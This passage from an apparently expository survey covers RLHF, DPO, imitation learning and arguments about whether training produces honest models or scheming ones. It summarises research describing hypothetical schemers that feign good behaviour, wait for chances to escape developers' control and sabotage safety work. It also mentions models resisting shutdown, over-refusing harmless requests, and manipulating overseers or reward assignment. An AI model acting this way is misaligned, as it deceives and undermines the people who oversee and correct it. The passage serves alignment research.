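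Reward models usually assume that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). DPO replaces each reward with the expression above. The term β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the predicted probability becomes

σ(β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)]).

DPO predicts which of two responses a person will prefer, using only the probabilities that the language model and the reference model assign to those responses. It adjusts the language model to make these predictions fit people's recorded choices, using the logistic loss from classification.

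For the painkiller question, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A means that people prefer B about 73% of the time. Under the optimal policy, the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to its probability under the reference model is 0.477, and the same quantity for A is −0.523. The difference is 1, so DPO also predicts 73%. Minimising the DPO loss gives the same optimal policy as RLHF if people's choices follow the assumed formula, the comparisons cover all the answers, and the network can express that policy.

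### What the equivalence covers

The objective for a training run is an average over the training prompts, and each of those prompts has one optimal policy. A prompt that never occurs in training adds nothing to the average, so the objective does not determine the answer to it, as in the example of the truthful and the pleasing assistant.

This applies to the penalty too. It measures divergence from the reference model only on training prompts, although people sometimes describe it as tying the new model to the old one. On other prompts, the new model can move any distance from the reference model without increasing the penalty. Whether it does depends on how the network generalises, because changing the weights for one prompt also affects the answers to others.

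The optimal policy also does not determine the weights. The filtered system and the fine-tuned model give the same answers but have different weights. A proof that two methods share an optimal policy therefore applies to safety on the training prompts, but not to off-distribution behaviour, resistance to further training, or the goal behind the behaviour.

### Gaps in the preference data

Suppose people compare only A with B and never see C. DPO then fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's at about 1.36 but does not constrain C's. A model with probabilities of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10 for A, B and C has the same loss as one with 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. In the second model, the preferred answer is less likely than it was before training. Researchers have seen this effect in practice and call it likelihood displacement. If C were a harmful answer, the second model would be far more dangerous than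 the first despite having the same loss.

With the same data, RLHF's reward model has to extrapolate a reward for C. The optimal probability of C is 0.07 if that reward is 0, 0.16 if it is 1, and 0.91 if it is 5. So neither method is safe against missing comparisons, but the outcome depends on how the reward model generalises in RLHF and on how the language model generalises in DPO.

### Two directions of KL divergence

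Korbak and colleagues note that a network may also be unable to express the optimal policy, π*. Training can then only approximate π*, and the best approximation depends on which direction of KL divergence the method minimises. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*), which is large when the model, π, often gives answers that π* seldom gives. Imitation minimises the forward divergence, KL(π*‖π), which is large when the model seldom gives answers that π* often gives.

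Suppose the target gives two good answers with probability 0.495 each and a bad answer with probability 0.01. The network can express only two policies. The first policy gives one good answer 98% of the time and each of the other two answers 1% of the time. The second gives all three answers equally often.

| Policy | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
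| Mostly one good answer | 0.63 | 1.59 | 0.01 |
| All three equally | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

RL produces the narrow policy and imitation produces the broad one, so the RL model gives the bad answer much less often. But it also almost never gives one of the good answers, and in a different case the answer lost this way might be the one that includes a warning.

Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target exactly, so the choice of direction does not affect the optimum if the network can express the target. Korbak and colleagues cite a method that minimises the forward divergence to the same kind of target and gets results comparable to RL's, which suggests that the direction does not have to matter much in practice.

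### Early stopping and the optimiser

Developers also stop training before it reaches the optimum, and some leave out the penalty and rely on stopping early to keep the model close to the reference model. When training stops early, the optimiser in the narrow sense can change the model's answers.

Suppose a developer trains on the painkiller question without a penalty. The model has an adjustable score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum. Ordinary gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to the answer's current probability multiplied by the amount its reward exceeds the average. B starts with three times C's probability, so at first its score rises three times as fast, and its lead over C grows.

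If the steps are very small, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.36, 0.52 and 0.12 when the average reward reaches 0.64, compared with 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 at the penalised optimum. When A has fallen to 0.01, B is at 0.95 and C is at 0.04. If training continued without limit, the warning would disappear, even though the raters never scored it lower.

Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities. In this model, each step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(hr), where h is the step size and r the reward, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. B remains exactly three times as likely as C. If the step sizes add up to t when training stops, the result is the penalised optimum for β = 1/t.

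The two runs share their objective, data, parameterisation and starting weights, so only the optimiser can explain the difference between them. Adding the KL penalty to both runs removes this difference if both are trained to the optimum. The exact correspondence between stopping time and penalty would not generally hold in a large network, because it has no separate score for each answer.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare early stopping with an explicit KL penalty. They discuss experiments in which the penalty let a model earn more reward from the reward model at the same distance from the reference model, but did not improve its answers by the true standard. They conclude that the kind of KL control probably matters little in practice as long as there is some, though they do not expect the Bayesian convergence result to hold for early stopping.

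### Mode collapse

The most visible sign that training has missed the Bayesian optimum is mode collapse, in which a model gives a few kinds of answer and neglects others that are just as good. Korbak and colleagues list reports that reward training reduced fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story writing and code generation. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model may also become useless by refusing even harmless requests, if refusing reliably earned reward.

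Hubinger and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the direction of the divergence. Pretraining penalises a model for giving too little probability to text a person wrote, so the model spreads its probability widely and sometimes writes things that no person would. RLHF penalises answers that people would not approve of, but does not require the model to give every answer they would approve of. The painkiller example shows another possible cause, since ordinary gradient ascent can remove variety even when the objective is neutral between two answers.

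Hubinger and colleagues think mode collapse might even help safety, because a model that often writes things no human would say is a poor predictor of humans. They worry more that it may be a sign of other, less visible departures from the optimum.

Mode collapse is also weak evidence against RL in particular. A well-known early example came from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Commenters on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had made this model by supervised training on highly rated examples. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RL against a reward model.

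### Whether RLHF produces a predictor or an agent

A pretrained language model predicts how a text will continue. Hubinger and colleagues propose using powerful models only as predictors, for instance to predict what careful human researchers would write. They therefore ask whether a model remains a predictor after RLHF. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that it does, but that it now predicts text on the assumption that some condition holds. They fear that RLHF instead turns the model into an agent, which chooses its outputs to achieve a goal.

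The Bayesian result gives the hypothesis limited support, because the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution updated on evidence. But an agent that had worked out which answers earn reward could produce the same probabilities on every training prompt. The theorem describes the probabilities but not the computation that produces them, so Hubinger and colleagues consider it an open question whether the hypothesis holds for real networks.

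Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition the model has adopted. When they reward helpfulness, the model might predict text by a very helpful AI or by one that is pretending to be helpful. A reward for images that contain a cat clearly corresponds to the condition that there is a cat, but a reward for images that raters find beautiful could correspond to a more beautiful world or to an author who wants the raters' approval.

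Hubinger and colleagues suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that an answer has the desired property. With β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the optimal policy weights each answer by its reference probability times the estimate. If the person gives one answer a 0.9 chance of being honest and another a 0.3 chance, the odds of the first against the second triple, as Bayes' rule requires. If this reward isn't possible, they recommend a bounded one. When every reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 1, the optimal policy can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

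Hubinger and colleagues doubt that replacing RL with a supervised method makes a model safer by default. One such method samples answers from the model, keeps those with high reward and trains the model to imitate them. They expect this to have essentially the same effect as an RL update. The painkiller example supports this expectation, because imitating only the reference model's answers that have a reward of 1 gives B and C probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the same policy that RL approaches as its penalty shrinks to zero.

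A decision transformer is another supervised alternative. During training, it learns to predict the reward first and then an answer that would receive it. The developer can then ask for an answer with a chosen reward. If the model's predictions are accurate, asking for a reward of 1 gives the same 0.75 and 0.25. The developer can also ask for a moderate reward to avoid demanding more capability than necessary. Hubinger and colleagues warn that someone could instead ask for a reward far above any in the training data, and the result would be hard to predict.

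They distrust both methods because the new data differ in kind from the pretraining data. Samples that developers have selected for high reward no longer represent the world as the original text did, and training on a model's own outputs encourages it to predict AI systems instead of people. By this reasoning, safety depends on where the data come from, and a method isn't necessarily safe because it is supervised.

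### Christiano's case for reinforcement learning

Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitation is probably false when the models compared are equally useful. He is uncertain, and expects the differences to be small enough that only experiments can settle the question. The models should be equally useful for this comparison because a developer who gives up RL may need a more capable model to do the same work, and greater capability brings its own risks.

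In the discussion of his essay, Christiano himself gives a simple argument for imitation, which is that an imitator will not deliberately take actions the demonstrator would not take, while a model trained by RLHF may find harmful and inventive ways to get reward. But he thinks most critics worry instead that RLHF makes scheming more likely, and he says he knows of no precise argument for that. Some RLHF models tend to say that they do not want to be shut down, but he rejects this as evidence. Another participant noted that large pretrained models without RLHF showed much the same tendency.

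Christiano later made a stronger claim about process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer rewards a proposed action based on their assessment of it, regardless of what happens after the model takes it. The overseer may first read the model's reasons or hear a debate about the action. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* notes that the approach is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

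Christiano had in mind a model that first solves problems by splitting them into parts and writing out its reasoning. Developers then train it to reach the same results more directly. They could use imitation for this second step, but he expects imitation to impair performance and introduce errors of its own. Process-based RL would avoid those problems, and he thinks its risks are roughly the same as imitation's. He said he would quickly change his mind if he saw some indication that process-based RL increased the risk of deceptive alignment at a fixed level of capability.

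His opponent in that exchange accepted part of the argument but thought it depended on how the overseer judges actions. If the overseer discusses a proposed action with many people and AI assistants, the proposal has already had consequences, and a model could learn to manipulate the discussion. The opponent also thought that replacing imitation with a new objective was more likely to cause problems than training a larger imitator. Both agreed that RL that rewards the outcomes of long tasks is riskier, since a capable model could raise its reward by interfering with whoever or whatever assigns it.

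Christiano's claim is about the objective. Process-based and outcome-based RL can use the same optimiser and update rule, and differ only in what the reward measures. If he is right, developers can keep using RL while removing much of its danger.

### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the fullest defence of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, so it would be a very bad imitator. Since training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from humans, an advanced one should not behave like this.

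One weakness of this argument is that no human has ever suddenly acquired overwhelming power, so the training data contain no examples of how people would use it. Some might well use it to dominate everyone else. The argument is therefore more convincing if imitation does not give the AI such power. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates, which makes it safer but also less useful.

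Cohen and Hutter also reply to several arguments that an imitator could contain a dangerous part. One argument is that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about next, so the imitator develops a component with the goal of predicting well. That component might then seek control over the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that two models of the component's actions would fit everything that has happened so far. In one, its actions affect only the calculation in progress. In the other, they also affect the world outside the computer. Cohen and Hutter expect the component to adopt the first model because it is simpler, and under that model it has no reason to seek control.

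This reply is a claim about inductive bias, because the two models agree on all past data and only a preference for simplicity favours one over the other. Cohen and Hutter give reasons why one is simpler, but their argument also requires gradient descent on a large network to favour simplicity in their sense, and whether it does is a separate question.

A KL penalty in RL keeps the model close to a reference model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unreliable protection when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. Such a predictor is uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions the person would almost never take, and an RL agent can exploit them.

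If the reference model gives an action probability p, the penalty for always taking that action is β log(1/p). Suppose the trusted person would take a harmful action once in a billion such cases, but the predictor, lacking data, gives it a probability of 1 in 100. The penalty for always taking the action is then about 4.6β, rather than the 20.7β it would be if the predictor were accurate, and a modest reward could outweigh it.

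Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, an idea from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability has an upper bound with the imitator in charge, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing. The imitator's requests for help also quickly become rarer. This guarantee is much firmer than the general argument for imitation, but it depends on a demonstrator being available to supply new data in unfamiliar situations.

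### Sparse rewards and behaviour absent from the data

Another argument against RL is that a reward can allow many different solutions. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches the top of a mountain 15 kilometres away. It might walk there, or exploit an error in the simulator to launch itself through the air. A reward based on every small movement of the feet would rule out most such solutions, and training the robot to imitate a walking person would have much the same effect.

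However, the robot with the single distant reward will almost never reach the top by chance, so training from random weights would usually fail. Practical RL succeeds because something else guides it, such as frequent rewards, the rules of a game or a pretrained model. A language model that already writes like a person begins RL with a strong tendency towards human-like solutions. The size of the danger therefore depends on how much freedom this guidance leaves, which varies widely across the methods called "RL". The freedom exists because the objective has many optimal policies, and the optimiser helps select among them.

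Some RL algorithms can also produce behaviour that no recorded example contains. A reader of Christiano's essay illustrates this with a small problem. Situation 1 can lead to situation 2 or 4, and situation 2 can lead to 3 or 5. Situation 3 has a high reward, 4 a medium one and 5 a low one. The recorded runs go from 2 to 3, from 1 to 4, and from 1 through 2 to 5.

A model that imitates the best recorded run from situation 1 goes to 4. Q-learning, an RL algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation, learns from the first run that 2 can lead to 3. It therefore goes from 1 through 2 to 3, a route that appears in none of the recorded runs. Both methods use the same records and rewards, so the difference comes from the learning rule. This is a difference between training methods in the wide sense, and it would remain if both used the same optimiser, whether Adam or SGD. The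 ability to find unrecorded routes makes RL useful but also harder to vet by looking at the recorded behaviour.

### Imitation and RL with the same target

Most arguments in the dispute compare methods with different optimal policies. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same target policy. Suppose a demonstrator answers the painkiller question with probabilities of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. Imitating this demonstrator has the same optimal policy as RL with the penalty. At the optimum, neither model gives any answer more often than the demonstrator does, so the simple argument for imitation applies equally to both. That argument is about the choice of target, because a human demonstrator is usually a safer target than whatever policy an imperfect reward produces.

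The methods still differ in where their training data comes from. An imitator learns from situations that the demonstrator reached, while on-policy RL uses situations that the model itself reaches. This matters in long tasks, where an imitator that makes a mistake in 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers. RL has the advantage of giving a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes, but developers can give an imitator similar practice by asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations that follow the imitator's mistakes.

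To get the evidence that would change Christiano's mind, researchers would have to train equally capable models towards the same behaviour, some by imitation and others by process-based RL, and test whether one method produced deceptive models more often.

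## Arguments about whether training selects honest or scheming models

Whether developers use imitation or reinforcement learning, the resulting model might behave well for the wrong reason. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described one such case, scheming, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where they called it deceptive alignment. Researchers disagree about whether training would produce a schemer when an honest model would score just as well. "Training method" here means gradient descent on a large network, with any mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning.

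### Three models with perfect scores

Suppose the question-answering assistant from the earlier example has become capable enough to make plans and to know that a company is training it. The raters still prefer the true answer in every training example. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes several kinds of model that could do well in such training, including these:

- An honest model has the goal its developers intended, which is to give true answers.
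- A score-seeker has the goal of a high rating on the current task, and it gives true answers because raters reward them.
- A schemer has a goal that reaches beyond the current task, such as running on as many computers as possible in ten years' time. It gives true answers because its developers might otherwise change its goal, and it would lose its chance of gaining power later.

After training, the honest model and the score-seeker may answer differently when the truth is unwelcome, as the truthful assistant and the pleasing one did. The schemer gives whichever answer keeps its developers' trust, until it sees a good chance to escape their control. Carlsmith considers schemers the most frightening of the three, because they would try hardest to hide their goals and might sabotage research meant to make later systems safe.

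All three have the same loss, so only inductive bias can determine which one training produces. Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* illustrates this with an image classifier. Developers train it on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another, so it could learn to sort by colour or by shape. When they swap the colours, the network always sorts by colour. Hubinger asks whether gradient descent produces schemers rather than honest models as consistently as it produces networks that sort by colour rather than shape.

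### Hubinger's argument under high path dependence

Because researchers understand inductive biases poorly, Hubinger makes his case under two opposite assumptions. One is high path dependence, meaning that similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model learns along the way. He cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT repeatedly on the same data. Some of the resulting models performed alike on new tests and others quite differently.

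The argument assumes that training tasks are so hard and varied that a model can score well only if it fully understands what its developers want. It also assumes that the model starts with proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game but always put the coin at the right-hand edge, so the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin around would correct that error, and Hubinger supposes that developers eventually correct all errors of this kind.

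From this starting point, gradient descent could change the model in several ways. Hubinger compares them by how many steps each way takes and how much each step improves performance.

Training could produce an honest model by improving its proxies until they match the intended goal exactly, but this would have to happen before the model understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely if the goal is complex. Once a proxy gives the right answer on 99 of every 100 training examples, only the remaining one pushes the weights to improve it. Learning about the world also lowers the loss, so the model will probably come to understand that it is in training while its proxies are still imperfect.

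Training could instead give the model the goal of doing whatever its developers want, and leave it to work out what that is. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This is usually its mother, but if the duckling sees a person first, it follows the person. Gradient descent would have to correct many similar mistakes about whose wishes count and how to identify them, so he expects this path to be long too.

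The path to scheming is shorter. Gradient descent extends a proxy goal the model already has into the distant future, so the goal of getting coins in this game becomes the goal of getting coins forever. If the model understands training, it can work out that the best way to get coins later is to do what its developers want now. It then uses everything it has learned about their wishes, and its performance improves at once. Hubinger argues that the model would then remain a schemer, because its answers in training would be the same whether its goal was coins or stamps, so the loss would not push gradient descent to change that goal.

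Hubinger doesn't treat the score-seeker as a separate class. He thinks a model is unlikely to have the reward itself as its goal, partly because "the reward" could mean a formula, a value in a computer's memory or something else, and a model would have to represent the right one.

### Objections to the short path

Gradient descent makes small changes, so it can lengthen a model's time horizon only if a slightly longer horizon slightly lowers the loss. Carlsmith calls this a serious objection but does not think it rules out the change. He compares the objection to the mistaken intuition that evolution could not produce eyes.

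A small calculation shows what the change requires. Let h be how far ahead the model's goals extend, and a be how well it understands that it is in training. Suppose that caring about the future distracts the model, which adds ch to the loss, while scheming lowers the loss by kha. The total effect is

ch − kha,

and its slope with respect to h is c − ka. Gradient descent therefore lengthens the horizon only if a is greater than c/k. If c is 1 and k is 4, the model's understanding must exceed 0.25. Below that level, training shortens the horizon.

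Understanding could pass this threshold for other reasons. Hubinger points out that a language model has to know about machine learning to predict machine learning papers, and that a model that acts in the world needs to understand its own situation. But the formula favours his argument by assuming that every small increase in h helps. If scheming is useful only when the model's goals extend past the end of training, a slightly longer horizon brings no benefit, so gradient descent would not start lengthening it.

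The order in which a model learns things could also favour honesty. A pretrained language model may already represent the idea of following instructions before fine-tuning gives it any long-term goals, so fine-tuning might attach the model's goals to that idea first. Carlsmith adds that early training rewards behaviour close to what developers intended, so by the time the model understands its situation, it may be closer to an honest or score-seeking model than to a schemer. Until then, training penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward on the current task.

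Carlsmith also reports Katja Grace's objection to the claim that a schemer's goal is stable. If the loss is the same whatever the schemer's goal is, other influences such as weight decay can change the goal without raising the loss. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme, because behaving well in training would not preserve its goal.

### Hubinger's argument under low path dependence

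Under low path dependence, similar training runs converge on essentially the same solution, whatever happens early on. Hubinger leaned slightly towards thinking that training works this way. Part of his evidence is grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic seems to learn nothing useful for a long time and then finds the exact method. He also cites random sampling of networks, which he takes to show that the details of gradient descent mostly do not matter.

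If this is right, the outcome depends on the properties of the finished model. Hubinger considers simplicity (how short a description of the model's algorithm can be) and speed (how little computation the algorithm needs). He is confident that both are components of inductive bias, but says researchers understand other components less well.

To compare lengths, he imagines a model with three parts: knowledge of the world, a method of planning and a goal. Every model that does well needs about the same knowledge and planning ability, so any difference in length comes from the goal. An honest model has to contain the intended goal or a reliable way of finding it, while a schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one such as making paperclips. The schemer's advantage in simplicity therefore grows as the intended goal gets more complicated.

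The schemer is slower because it has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should behave well. Hubinger doubts that this will protect developers from schemers, because he thinks a strong bias towards speed makes models worse at generalising. His evidence comes from language models of different sizes trained to translate. The smallest that fitted the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. However, a network with fewer parameters is smaller as well as faster, so the result could equally count against a bias towards one kind of simplicity.

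### The arithmetic of a simplicity bias

A standard way to express a preference for simplicity is to give each model a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length of its description in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. If an honest model takes 1,000 bits to describe and a schemer takes 990, the odds in favour of the schemer are 2^10, or 1,024, to 1.

Now suppose inductive bias also penalises the schemer's extra reasoning by 12 bits. The schemer's effective length rises to 1,002 bits, so the odds of getting the schemer rather than the honest model become 1 to 4. Its probability falls from 99.9% to 20%.

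Nobody has measured either number. Hubinger believes that training favours schemers by default, but he does not know by how much. If the gap is 10 bits, he thinks a modest measure such as combining several models might close it. If it is 10,000 bits, developers might have to change training fundamentally.

The number of possible schemers matters as well as the length of their descriptions. Suppose each schemer's description is 10 bits longer than the honest model's, but there are 4,096 schemers. Each has 1/1,024 of the honest model's weight, so together they outweigh it by 4 to 1.

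Description length also depends on the language used. Computer scientists often ignore this, because translating between two programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. Carlsmith is unsure whether it can safely be ignored here. If the fixed number is larger than 10, changing the language could reverse the comparison between a schemer of 990 bits and an honest model of 1,000 bits. Carlsmith therefore prefers to count the parameters a network uses to carry out an algorithm, although there is no settled way to do this either.

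### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith presents the counting argument separately from any claim about simplicity. An honest model needs the intended goal, and a score-seeker needs the goal of a high score. A schemer could value paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else over the long term, provided that good behaviour in training helps it gain power. There are therefore more possible high-scoring schemers than other high-scoring models. The conclusion of the strict version is that, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

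Carlsmith also cites a related argument by Mark Xu. A capable model pursues many things, most of them only as a means to something else. So most models that pursue a given objective probably do so as a means to another one.

Carlsmith doubts the strict version's assumption that every individual model is equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it does not follow that Bob probably ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Gradient descent might likewise favour honest models as a class, even if there are few of them. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, the weaker claim that scheming deserves to be taken seriously because so many goals could lead to it.

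Training can also overcome a very large numerical advantage for scheming goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each training step rules out half of the remaining scheming goals. Then 100 steps would cancel the advantage, and Carlsmith understands that a very large training run may have more than a million. This helps only if the steps rule out schemers more often than honest models. When both have the same loss on every example, the loss cannot select between them, so the selection has to come from inductive bias or from some disadvantage that scheming has in training.

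Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raised a more general objection in 2024. They argued that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network learns to answer yes or no from 100 training examples, and developers then test it on 20 new ones. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer the new examples while fitting all the training data. Only 211 of them get at least 18 of the 20 right. If every way were equally likely, a network would have about a 0.02% chance of doing that well, yet real networks often do.

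Defenders of the counting argument reply that one should count programs, weighted by simplicity, instead of giving every function equal weight. A program that lists all 120 answers takes about 120 bits. The 2²⁰ such lists that fit the training data have a combined weight of 2²⁰ × 2^−120, or 2^−100. A 10-bit rule that produces the right answers has a weight of 2^−10, which is 2⁹⁰ times the combined weight of the lists. This way of counting predicts that networks will generalise when a short rule fits the data.

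The reply answers the objection but makes the argument for scheming much less certain. A large number of possible schemers is no longer enough to support the argument, because their combined weight depends on how long their descriptions are. Anyone who uses the argument must therefore estimate these lengths, which have not been measured, just as in the argument from simplicity.

### How large the simplicity advantage might be

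To estimate the advantage, Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. A schemer would save less than that, because it also has to understand honesty to give the answers its developers want.

A simpler goal can save parameters only in how the model connects a concept it already has to its goals. Carlsmith compares this to storing the location of an entry in a database. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, the simplest possible goal saves at most 50 parameters compared with an average one, or one 20-billionth of the model's parameters. He doesn't claim that real networks store goals this way.

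Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect training, and the importance of a 50-bit advantage depends on which one applies. Simplicity may help a model get a better score, because it can use the parameters its goal doesn't need for other tasks. In that case, 50 parameters out of a trillion should make almost no difference. Alternatively, simplicity may be part of inductive bias and matter even when scores are equal. With weights of 2^−L, a 50-bit advantage then gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1.

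Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, but he does not assume this himself. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, and the path of training did not matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, just because hydrogen was easier to specify. Carlsmith finds a goal connected with the training tasks more plausible. But if concepts that are prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, the model also becomes more likely to pursue the intended goal or the score.

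### The cost of scheming

A schemer must do some reasoning that an honest model does not need. It must work out that good behaviour now serves its long-term goal, and check from time to time whether it can safely escape. If it also tries to undermine its developers in the meantime, it must plan the sabotage and avoid getting caught. Carlsmith thinks deciding to behave well may be easy, but expects the checks to be harder, especially if developers set traps that look like opportunities. He compares the schemer's position to planning a theft in a police state where the police keep inviting people to steal.

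Carlsmith compares the extra computation that scheming requires with the benefit of a simpler goal by imagining a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps of computation in sequence. If deciding to behave well takes at least ten of those steps, the schemer uses about 0.1% of its sequential computation on scheming. It could save at most about 0.0001% of its parameters by not representing a concept like honesty. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

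The calculation is only suggestive, because a percentage of computation and a percentage of parameters are different quantities, and nobody knows how much each affects the score. A network might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion that it should behave well instead of working it out each time. In either case, the extra reasoning would be almost no disadvantage.

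Developers may be able to make scheming a greater disadvantage in training. Carlsmith suggests limiting a model's time and computation, making it plan in text that people can read, and building traps that are harder to recognise. Hubinger is less hopeful about readable reasoning, because a schemer can write an innocent explanation. He guesses that checking the text is worth about two bits, which would reduce the odds of 1,024 to 1 in the earlier example only to 256 to 1.

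Overall, Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model would be scheming to a substantial degree. The estimate is for a model somewhat above human level that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has been trained with pretraining and RLHF on varied, long, real-world tasks. He says the number is a gut estimate and doesn't come from a quantitative model.

### Trading loss against inductive bias

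If extra reasoning lowers a schemer's score, the schemer and the honest model do not have equal losses, so which one training selects depends on the loss as well as on inductive bias. One can look for the model with the lowest loss among those that inductive bias favours to a given degree, or for the model that inductive bias favours most among those with a given loss. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger argued that these are dual problems, meaning two ways of stating the same problem, given the right constants.

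The constants can determine which model training selects. Suppose an honest model has a loss of 0.100 and a length of 1,000 bits, while a schemer has a loss of 0.101 and a length of 990 bits. If training selects the shortest model with a loss of at most 0.101, it selects the schemer. If it selects the model with the lowest loss among those of at most 1,000 bits, it selects the honest one. The two problems have the same solution when both limits correspond to the same exchange rate between loss and length. If training minimises the loss plus λ times the length, it selects the schemer when λ is above 0.0001 per bit and the honest model when λ is below that.

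Carlsmith accepts that the two problems may be equivalent but thinks it may still matter which one people study. If someone is looking very hard for the cheapest house, he would predict their choice from prices, even if they also have other preferences that he understands poorly. In the same way, he thinks it may be more useful to ask which model gets the higher score. Whether it is depends on how much "slack" training leaves, which is Carlsmith's word for how far models can fall short of the best possible score. With a lot of slack, small differences in simplicity or speed may have little effect compared with everything else that influences training.

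Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a related idea, the behavioural selection model, in 2025. They treat a model's motivations as patterns of thought that gain influence when they lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Score-seeking, scheming and a patchwork of narrower motives that happens to suit the training tasks can all lead to such behaviour. Selection on behaviour therefore rules out motives that score badly, but does not favour one motive over another that scores equally well.

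In the painkiller example, two answers with equal reward kept their original odds at the penalised optimum. If honesty and scheming earn the same reward, the outcome likewise depends on how common each was before training and how training changes the balance between them.

### Whether one optimiser favours scheming more than another

None of these arguments is a reason to expect one optimiser to produce more schemers than another. Hubinger writes about gradient descent and Carlsmith about SGD, but both mean neural network training in general. Their arguments would be the same if developers used Adam, Shampoo or Muon.

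To draw a conclusion about scheming from the theorems that link optimisers to norms, a researcher would have to show that an optimiser's preference for a given norm makes a large network favour shorter or faster algorithms, and that schemers use shorter or slower algorithms than honest models. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith connects simplicity or speed to the norms of particular optimisers.

In Hubinger's low path dependence scenario, the specifics of gradient descent hardly matter, so switching from SGD to Adam should have little effect on whether a model schemes. In the high path dependence scenario, the optimiser could matter because it changes the order in which a network learns things. For example, Muon boosts weak patterns in the gradient, which might help an early tendency to scheme become stronger, but might equally help the network learn from the rare examples that distinguish a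 proxy from the intended goal. A change of seed could also alter the outcome in this scenario, so a researcher would need many runs to detect any effect of the optimiser.

Weight decay is the closest thing to an optimiser setting whose effect on scheming can be predicted from these arguments. In the discussion at Hubinger's talk, a participant reported that grokking had stopped in one experiment when researchers turned weight decay off, and Hubinger agreed that weight decay was mostly responsible for grokking. If weight decay pushes networks towards simple solutions, and schemers have simpler goals, then stronger weight decay should make scheming more likely. Both conditions are uncertain. Weight decay is also arguably part of the objective, since it penalises large weights, even though programmers often build it into the optimiser.

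Hubinger and Carlsmith give reasons to expect that training methods, in the wide sense, differ in how likely they are to produce schemers. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone will not produce them, because predicting text is a simple objective, whereas RLHF may set a more complicated goal that is harder to learn exactly. Carlsmith expects training on long tasks to increase the risk, because it encourages long-term goals. He suggests using shorter tasks and searching for bad goals before the model understands its situation. All of these proposals change the objective or the data, so they do not show that a developer could reduce scheming by changing the optimiser alone.

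## Experiments in which models with equal scores behave differently

The arguments about scheming assume that training can produce models that score equally well but differ in ways that matter for safety. Researchers have tested this assumption on behaviour that is easier to measure than scheming, such as the use of shortcuts or the pursuit of a wrong goal. Most of their experiments use the same optimiser (the training method in the narrow sense) for every model and vary the seed, the network or the starting weights.

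### Shortcuts in judging sentences

Hubinger cited repeated fine-tuning of the language model BERT as evidence for path dependence. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

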